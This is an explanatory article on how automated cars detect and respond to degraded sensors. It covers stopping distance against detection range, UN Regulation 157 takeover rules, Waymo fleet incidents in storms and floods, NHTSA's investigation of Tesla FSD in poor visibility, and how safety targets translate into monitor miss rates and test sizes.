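A car does not have to try these responses in order. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, and a car that loses its main computer may only be able to stop, using a backup.

Cleaning the sensors can make it unnecessary to slow down, reduce functions or stop. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), an automatic cleaning system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear so that the company's cars don't have to pull over.

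Engineers can also plan in advance what a damaged car may still do. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe two proposals. A "restricted ODD" is a smaller version of the normal operational design domain (ODD), in which a vehicle with a fault may keep driving. A "μ-ODD" covers rare conditions in which the vehicle can do less, such as freezing weather, when it drives more slowly. Both need evidence that the remaining sensors are good enough. A car that relied on BEVFusion could not keep driving on its cameras after losing its LiDAR, because that detector's mAP without LiDAR was zero.

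### Matching speed to detection range

To avoid hitting a stationary object, a car has to be able to stop within the distance at which it detects the object. Without the image age and safety margin in the earlier formula for late images, the stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

with speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 30 + 75 = 105 metres.

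If fog cuts the detection range to 60 metres, the highest speed that still allows a stop is

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t) = 6 · (√21 − 1) ≈ 21.5 metres a second

or 77 kilometres an hour. Rain can lower this further by making the road slippery. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, its limit with the same 60-metre range is 16.2 metres a second. Waymo's cars reduce their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower grip.

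If degradation goes undetected, the car loses its stopping margin but drives as before. If it continues at 30 metres a second and first detects a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, it travels 30 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 30 metres for braking, and the car hits the lorry at 23.2 metres a second (84 kilometres an hour). A monitor that detects the fog but overestimates the range helps only partly. If it estimates the range at 80 metres, the car slows to 25.6 metres a second and hits the lorry at 15.5 metres a second.

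Slowing down also takes time. Slowing from 30 to 21.5 metres a second at 2 metres per second squared takes more than 4 seconds and about 110 metres, and the car is too fast for its detection range throughout. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a boundary, set by distance and speed, beyond which a car can no longer meet its safety goal and can only reduce the harm. At 30 metres a second, the car is already past that boundary if it first detects an object less than 105 metres away.

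A car can also lose an object it has already detected. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a real-vehicle test in which several detectors recognised a stop sign with high confidence from about 28 to 12 metres away, then lost it within the critical range. They all missed the sign, so comparing their outputs would not have exposed the error. A human driver was controlling the speed, but software that did not retain the earlier detection might have released the brakes at that point.

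### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 kilometres an hour while a driver stays ready to take over. They may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each maximum speed that a manufacturer declares. These are some of the values:

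| Maximum speed (km/h) | Minimum detection range (m) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 46 |
| 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 120 | 130 |
| 130 | 150 |

The ranges assume braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 100 kilometres an hour, braking takes 77 metres, which leaves 13 metres, or about half a second, before the brakes must engage. That reaction time is short for a person but reasonable for a computer.

Approval tests check the declared detection range, but fog or dirt can shorten it later. The system must therefore adapt its maximum speed to the actual detection range and grip, so that it can still stop before a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. Manufacturers must also describe how the system detects and compensates for conditions that shorten its range. The regulation gives examples, such as slowing down, not switching on or handing control back to the driver, but does not prescribe a method for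 measuring the range.

One suggested self-check requires the system to have detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range after each start. This could reveal a dirty sensor, but passing the check in clear air does not show that the system will have the same range in fog half an hour later. The United Nations rules require self-checks throughout the drive, but on an empty road there may be nothing far enough away to test the range.

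Lane changes depend on the view behind the car. The system may make one only if its sensors meet the range requirements to the front, side and rear and no failure limits its ability to do so safely. If it detects no vehicle approaching in the next lane, it must assume that a fast one is just beyond its rear detection range. For an ordinary lane change, it then needs a rear range of

d = Δv · B + Δv² / (2A) + v · C

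Here v is the car's own speed, Δv is how much faster the assumed vehicle is going, B is that driver's reaction time of 0.4 seconds, A is a tolerable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and C is a gap of 1 second. On a road with a limit of 130 kilometres an hour, the assumed vehicle travels at 160. If the car is travelling at 100, Δv is 16.7 metres per second and d is 6.7 + 46.3 + 27.8 = 81 metres. If mud on a rear sensor cut its range to 60 metres, the car would have to stay in its lane.

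The limits are looser in an emergency. When the car moves towards a slower lane during a stop, A rises to 3.7 and C falls to half a second. With the same reaction time, the car then needs only 58 metres, so it could still reach the slower lane with the muddy sensor.

The rules for handing over control work as follows:

1. When the system detects a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, or unexpected bad weather that it cannot handle, it immediately asks the driver to take over. It uses a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both.
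2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger and, if the car is moving, adds a physical signal such as vibration.
3. It keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop.
4. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds at the earliest. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.
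5. When the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car must not move again without manual input.

If a car travels at 130 kilometres an hour for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers 361 + 163 = 524 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. But bad weather can count as unplanned, and sensors with a range of 150 metres cannot detect a fog bank 524 metres ahead. The car may have to drive into the fog with degraded sensors before the driver takes over, which is a good reason to slow down as soon as the request begins.

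The supplements adopted up to 2025, as listed on GlobalAutoRegs' page for the *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), mention no change to the detection ranges or the 10-second rule. The *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the broader 2026 UN regulation on automated driving.

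### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is a stable state, often a safe stop, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. Kröger and Brettin stress that it is the state with the least risk in the circumstances and may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it ends well.

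If fog makes a car stop in a live lane, the car becomes an obstacle that the fog also hides from drivers behind. A driver who can see 60 metres and arrives at 30 metres a second would hit it at 23.2 metres a second, as in the lorry example. A tunnel may have no hard shoulder, and a stopped car there can block emergency services. If one camera mists over inside a tunnel, using the other sensors to drive slowly to the exit may well be safer than stopping.

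How hard the car brakes also affects whether it is hit from behind. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the second car needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop. If the first car also brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 75 metres. That leaves the second car only 105 metres, including the gap, and it hits the first. If the first car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, it stops in 112.5 metres, and the second car stops 22.5 metres behind it.

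Regulation 157 calls for stopping where it reduces risk the most under the circumstances, such as on a hard shoulder. Only systems that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre may operate above 60 kilometres an hour. If the car cannot reach a better place, it stops in its own lane.

An aircraft on final approach cannot stop. If the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested failed 60 metres above the ground, an aircraft descending at 3.7 metres a second would have about 16 seconds until touchdown. The pilot can go around, which means adding power and climbing away to try again or land elsewhere. A go-around requires working engines, enough fuel, and instruments that measure height and orientation without the camera.

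Driverless cars have sometimes caused problems by stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as their safety rules required but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and a police officer had to intervene. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2026, a car reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. The collection consists of stops that went wrong, so it can't show how often stopping is the right choice.

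Getting a stopped car moving again is also difficult. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check, a person or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons for such a stop, including sensor faults, fog banks and heavy rain. They found no detailed rules for a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. A remote operator then has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or drive to another place with reduced functions. The operator may have unreliable data and be looking after several other vehicles at the same time.

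### Switching modes without flickering

A car that slows down and speeds up at the same threshold can switch between the two continually. Suppose it enters a slow mode whenever its estimated detection range is below 60 metres and leaves it otherwise. In steady fog with a true range of exactly 60 metres, random errors would put about half of the estimates above the threshold and half below. With ten independent estimates a second, the car would change modes about five times a second.

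Hysteresis prevents this by using two thresholds. The car enters the slow mode below 60 metres but leaves it only above 80. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 metres, 80 metres is four standard deviations above 60, and random error produces an estimate that high about once in 32,000 estimates, or once every 53 minutes. Requiring the estimate to stay above 80 metres for several seconds would almost eliminate these accidental switches.

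Hysteresis keeps the car in the slow mode for longer than necessary. If the fog thins until the range is 75 metres, the car keeps to 21.5 metres a second although 24.6 would be safe. Engineers usually have good reason to accept this, since leaving the slow mode too early is more dangerous than leaving it too late. However, having two thresholds does not correct a range estimate that is consistently too high.

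The car's own response can also cause switching. Valeo's soiling detector often mistook motion blur at high speed for dirt. A car with such a detector might slow down, which removes the blur and ends the alarm, then speed up and trigger the alarm again. A wider gap between thresholds would not help much, but software could record the speed at which the alarm began and test the camera another way before the car returns to that speed.

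Regulation 157 requires much stronger hysteresis. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start, even if the sensors recover within seconds.

### How driverless fleets respond

When one event affects many cars at once, their requests for help can overwhelm the people who support them. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark junctions as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. The surge in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo then told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought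 the cars back to their depots in waves.

The sensors were working in this case, but widespread fog or snow could create the same kind of queue. Suppose 60 cars request help each minute and a team can answer only 40. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait 15 minutes. So a fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026.

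A car can also detect a danger but respond too mildly, for example by slowing down when it needs to stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

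Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operating conditions on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that might flood. Even so, cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta in May, and Waymo paused its service there and in five other cities. The company told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. Its cars also measure road conditions and share the measurements with the rest of the local fleet. *Creating an all-weather Driver* mentions clear guidelines for when cars may operate but gives no limits for rainfall or visibility, so outsiders cannot judge how much margin the guidelines leave.

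Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service twice in November 2026, first in reaction to a storm and then ahead of forecast storms. The first pause began at about 11 a.m. on 18 November. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one car blocked a flooded junction that day and another was disabled on a flooded road. The second pause began at 4 a.m. five days later, after several days of talks with the city. In Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and would return gradually as the weather improved.

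## Warning a human driver in time: the Tesla investigation

Unlike a robotaxi, a car with driver assistance has a driver who can take over when sensors fail, but that driver may not know that the cameras have stopped working well. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. In a long-running investigation, the US regulator NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver early enough.

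### From glare to brake pedal

A successful warning involves five events: the degradation begins, the system recognises it, an alert appears, the driver understands the alert, and the driver acts. The car keeps moving throughout. If the driver then brakes to a stop, the total distance is

D = v · (t_r + t_a + t_d) + v² / (2a)

Here t_r is the time the system needs to recognise the degradation, and t_a is the further delay before the alert. The takeover time t_d runs from the alert to the driver's first braking or steering, so it includes the time the driver needs to understand the situation and begin to act. The last term is the braking distance from the previous section.

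Takeover times vary widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency.

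| Time | What it represents | Distance at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | Fastest average in the 129 studies | 21 m |
| 2.7 seconds | Overall average | 81 m |
| 10 seconds | Usual minimum wait for the driver under UN Regulation 157 | 300 m |
| 26 seconds | Slowest driver in the simulator | 780 m |

Many of these experiments let drivers look away until the car asked for help. An FSD driver is supposed to watch the road, which should shorten the takeover time. However, people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, an effect Digital Trends (2026) calls automation complacency. The first touch of the brake is also weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation.

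Suppose low sun blinds a car's cameras 150 metres before a stationary lorry. At 30 metres a second and with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop. That leaves 2.5 seconds for the car to recognise the problem and alert the driver, and for the driver to react. An average driver would be slightly too late even if the alert appeared instantly. If recognising the problem and issuing the alert take 1 second in total, the car hits the lorry at 20.8 metres a second (75 km/h).

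The car can start slowing down before the driver reacts. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment the alert appears, the same driver hits the lorry at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). Early, mild braking can therefore make up for much of the driver's delay, but only if the system has recognised the glare.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies that car as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

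Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras are no longer reliable. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA's documents do not establish a connection between the two, though the timing suggests one.

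On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). By then the count had reached nine crashes, including the fatal one. The main finding in the closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), was that in the crashes that investigators had reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

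NHTSA does not state how many crashes involved each failure, although the failures need different remedies. A monitor that never detects glare needs better training or a different sensor. If the monitor detects glare but the alert comes late, a lower threshold or a faster alert might be enough. Investigators found additional crashes in Tesla's answers. In these crashes, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

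By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean an earlier alert, a slower impact or no crash at all. Even if it had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. This is good evidence that the monitor can fail dangerously. But three out of nine is not the monitor's success rate, though Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls it a failing grade. If FSD warns a driver about fog and the driver takes over safely, there is no crash to report, so the nine cases are almost no evidence of how often the monitor fails.

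The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. In the document that opened the new phase, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA lists six more recent incidents for analysis. It estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number of cars with FSD rather than the number found to have a fault.

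NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect since 2024. Its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), described a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The alleged defect is now a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In principle, a camera-only system that cannot drive through fog could pass this narrower test by recognising the fog and alerting the driver in time.

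The table separates what investigators have found from what they or Tesla allege.

| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nine crashes happened in reduced visibility, one of them fatal | Crash and media reports | Recorded by NHTSA |
| Detection failed or alerts came too late in the crashes reviewed | NHTSA's review of incident data | Finding of the preliminary evaluation |
| The update may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's analysis | Company estimate |
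| The degradation detection system is defective, both in its original form and after the update | NHTSA's concerns about the incident data | Allegation under investigation |
| Photon counting eliminates degradation from glare | Tesla's public statements | Company claim |

### What a full test of the monitor needs

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a useful guide to testing any monitor that depends on a human response. These are some of its main points:

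| Information requested | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Time from when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it | How far the car travels before the monitor reacts |
| Time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages | How long the driver has to respond |
| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Whether the car gains time for the driver |
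| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where a driver will get no warning |
| Detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the alert comes before the range is too short |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether Tesla trained and tested the monitor on the conditions in the crashes |
| Correct alerts, false alarms, misses and correct silences, with the alarm threshold | How often the monitor is wrong, and in which direction |
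| Research on drivers' reaction times | Whether ordinary drivers can act on the alert |

A monitor's detection rate has to account for when its alerts arrive. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 95 of 100 cases of dangerous glare, but only 60 of those alerts come at least 5 seconds before the car reaches a hazard. Its detection rate is 95% if every alert counts, even one half a second before impact, but 60% if only alerts that come early enough to be useful count.

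Tesla also has to break the data down by condition, because a good overall score could hide a failure in airborne dust, as the detector SOLOFusion's average hid its weakness in snow. NHTSA asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. These will show what Tesla means by "fog" or "glare", but they are too few to measure how often the labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels were wrong, there would be a 35% chance that all ten examples were labelled correctly.

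NHTSA requests these figures for two components, which it calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks which of the crashed cars had the Ranker. Investigators need that information to tell whether a crash happened despite the newer software or because the car lacked it.

Another request covers every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility or the needless braking they cause. Tesla has good reason to want fewer of these, since drivers who get repeated false alerts learn to ignore the real ones. But if Tesla simply raised the alarm threshold, the monitor would miss more real cases, and those misses would take much longer to notice than the smoother ride.

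NHTSA therefore asks how each change affected misses and how Tesla made the change, since more varied training data or better labels can reduce both misses and false alarms.

Even complete answers would need an independent check, because they come from the company under investigation. Engineers could run a track test in which they drive towards a soft dummy car in artificial fog or strong light, film the screen and the driver's feet, and time all five events. They would need drivers who do not know when the fog or light is coming, since a driver who expects it reacts faster than one on an ordinary trip.

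### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

A reasonable argument for a milder alert is that drivers may stop paying attention to a chime that sounds whenever the cameras are slightly impaired. Tesla could instead reserve red and a sound for when the driver must take over at once. Still, NHTSA has grounds for concern, because drivers in the 129 studies of takeover times took over faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual.

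A silent alert is a particular problem for a driver who is watching the road as they should, because the Model 3 and Model Y show alerts on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. If the driver glances at the screen every 10 seconds, a silent alert goes unnoticed for 5 seconds on average, in which time a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres. By contrast, UN Regulation 157 requires the lane keeping systems it covers to add a sound or vibration from the start.

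The driver also has to know what the alert means. "FSD Degraded" describes the state of the software but does not tell the driver what to do. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its 2024 letter, the agency had already raised the possibility that drivers did not realise they had to judge whether conditions were suitable for FSD. Relying on drivers for that judgement in effect asks them to enforce the system's operational design domain (ODD).

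Tesla's publicity makes that judgement harder. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by the company and Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take over when fog appears, and may not take a yellow message seriously.

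Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore disable both the road cameras, by dazzling them, and the driver check, by making the driver put on sunglasses. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing to selected users in November 2026, is meant to make the check work more often with hats and sunglasses. But the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) also mention less strict monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where the car travels farther during each second of inattention.

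### "Radar Saves Us"

The papers Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation included an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The agency has asked Tesla for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design change.

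The title alone is poor evidence that Tesla knew it needed radar. The document could describe recent cases in which radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, which would be damaging, or it could equally concern an early version of the camera software that Tesla has since replaced. The dates and test records that NHTSA requested should settle this. Jalopnik quotes Musk's public explanation for turning radar off: "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). NHTSA has also asked for any tests of the camera-only system in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, which would be more informative than the title or the quotation.

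### Tesla's case and the photon-counting claim

Tesla's main defence is that the driver is in charge. According to a news report reposted by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, the company has argued before regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. This is a serious argument in fog, which a driver can see as well as any camera. It is weaker when the driver and the camera see different things. For example, a driver behind a sun visor may see the road clearly and not know that glare has washed out the camera's image.

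In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk also says that cameras and digital neural networks have the same strengths and weaknesses as eyes and brains, and that someone who drives well in California will not drive as well in a Manhattan blizzard. But a person who cannot see usually notices, and NHTSA is questioning whether FSD can detect when its cameras cannot see.

Tesla has made a stronger technical claim about glare. According to NHTSA, the company has said publicly, including on that April 2025 call, that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the neural network receives raw pixel readings instead of a finished picture from the image signal processor. This could preserve differences between bright objects that the processor would remove. Suppose raw readings run from 0 to 4,095 and the processor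 turns everything above 3,500 white. A lorry at 3,600 and the sky at 3,900 would look identical in the picture but remain distinct in the raw data.

If the sun saturates both pixels at 4,095, their raw readings are identical too. Glare also adds noise before that point, because the count at a pixel that receives N photons on average varies randomly by about √N. If the road sends 400 photons to a pixel and a dark object sends 50 fewer, the noise is about 20 and the object stands out. If glare adds 9,600 photons to both, the noise rises to about 100, twice the difference between them. Averaging over 100 pixels would reduce the noise to about 10 and reveal the object again, but a distant pedestrian may not cover that many.

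The claim that photon counting "eliminates" glare therefore needs test results to support it, and it does not extend to fog or dust, because raw readings cannot restore light that these have blocked. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the change or in which cars. It has since asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. The last request is the most useful because investigators can check Tesla's answer for each crash against video.

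### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moves the deadline to 23 September for the requests on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the crash details, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. Answers to the requests on recognition times, counts of misses and the change from red to yellow were still due on 12 August.

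The public may never see much of the reply. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its earlier answers secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to damage the brand. Some of that material may well be commercially sensitive, but Tesla could publish the monitor's miss rate and the length of its warnings without revealing how the software works. A driver deciding whether to use FSD on a foggy motorway has an obvious interest in both.

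In October 2026, Digital Trends still listed the engineering analysis among NHTSA's continuing investigations. As of early December, there was no public sign of a recall or a closure. In the release notes for version 15, Tesla promises "improved speed handling" in bad weather but gives no figures for how soon FSD recognises glare, fog or dust, or how long the driver then has to respond.

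## Showing that safety requirements still hold

NHTSA has asked Tesla how often its monitor misses glare, fog and dust, but a miss rate is hard to judge without a limit to compare it with. That limit has to come from a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as a maximum injury rate.

### From an injury rate to a miss rate

For degradation that a monitor is supposed to detect,

residual hazard rate = rate of degradation × share missed × chance that a miss causes harm

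Suppose a car meets one episode of dangerous glare, fog or dirt every 100 hours, and an episode that the monitor misses has a 1% chance of injuring someone. If the target is 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, or one in 10 million hours, the permitted share m follows from

0.01 × m × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

This gives m = 0.001, so the monitor may miss at most one episode in 1,000.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with the same structure. The paper describes how BMW assured the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The formula splits the chance of harm into the chance of a collision and the chance that the collision injures someone, so the 1% above might be 10% × 10%.

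The target injury rate is based on human driving. In an example with illustrative figures, manual driving in comparable traffic causes 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system's rate must be lower by a safety factor, and a factor of 1.5 would give the 10⁻⁷ per hour used here. That limit covers every hazard, including brake failures and bad decisions. If sensor degradation may account for only a tenth of it, the monitor may miss at most one degradation episode in 10,000.

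### How many episodes a test needs

If a monitor misses a share m of episodes, the chance that it catches all of n independent episodes is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 0.001, engineers need enough episodes that a monitor with m = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A single miss during the test raises the number of episodes required from 3,000 to about 4,750. If one episode occurs every 100 hours, collecting even 3,000 takes 300,000 hours of driving, or a little over a year for 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day.

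The episodes also have to be independent. Errors in successive images are correlated, so ten thousand images from one foggy morning count as one episode, or a few at most. Engineers can collect episodes faster by making fog on a test track, but then they have to show that it resembles fog on the road. A software update weakens the evidence unless they can show that the update does not affect the monitor.

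Werling and colleagues try to avoid such long road tests by measuring each sensor separately and calculating how the whole system behaves. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. With a standard correction for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

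p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system as a unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many as the calculation requires.

The saving depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose heavy snow blinds two of the sensors together in one encounter in 10,000. That alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, which is nine times the calculated value. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, and their framework includes a separate analysis of failures that depend on each other.

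Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) can reduce the amount of evidence needed much more. The example traffic-jam system does not operate in rain. If a restriction like this cut dangerous episodes from one per 100 hours to one per 1,000, the monitor could miss one in 100 episodes and still meet the target, and about 300 episodes would be enough to test it. The car would still have to recognise rain reliably, or the episodes would continue. The target may also become stricter, because human drivers, too, have fewer accidents in easy conditions.

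### Adding false alarms and failed fallbacks

Even a monitor that catches every episode does not make the car safe by itself. The fallback can fail, and a false alarm can make the car stop when it would have been safer to keep driving. One way to divide the budget of 10⁻⁷ is as follows:

| Source of harm | Assumptions | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed episodes | One episode per 100 hours, 1 in 2,000 missed, 1% chance of harm | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
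| Failed fallbacks | One episode per 100 hours, 1 in 4,000 fallbacks fails, 1% chance of harm | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| False alarms | One per 1,000 hours, 1 in 40,000 causes harm | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | 10⁻⁷ |

The monitor may now miss only half as many episodes as before, so the test doubles to about 6,000 episodes.

A more sensitive monitor can make this car more dangerous. Suppose lowering the alarm threshold halves the number of missed episodes but raises false alarms to one per 100 hours. Missed episodes then cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour and false alarms cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the total roughly triples, to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

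### Injecting faults

The chance that a miss causes harm is difficult to measure on the road, because driving into fog with the monitor disabled is unsafe. Engineers can estimate it by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and following its effects. They can corrupt raw sensor data, as Possenti and colleagues' toolkit does, and run the perception and driving software on the result. This tests the whole chain from sensor to brakes, though the last part needs a closed-loop test rather than a recorded drive. The results apply only to the sensors and detector tested.

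In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) bypass the sensors and put errors directly into the list of objects that the perception software passes to the driving software. A missed car then has the same effect whether mud, fog or a software fault caused it. They call all such errors, including missed objects, hallucinations.

In their simulation, a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights by finding a gap between five cars. They ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with error injection switched on. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) by 3.09, from a baseline of about 0.01. The table gives the result for each type of error.

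| Injected error | What the driving software received | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car removed | 5.20 |
| Blind region | Every car in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide removed | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Cars rotated 5 to 25 degrees from their true direction | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car that did not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
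| Linear drift | Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

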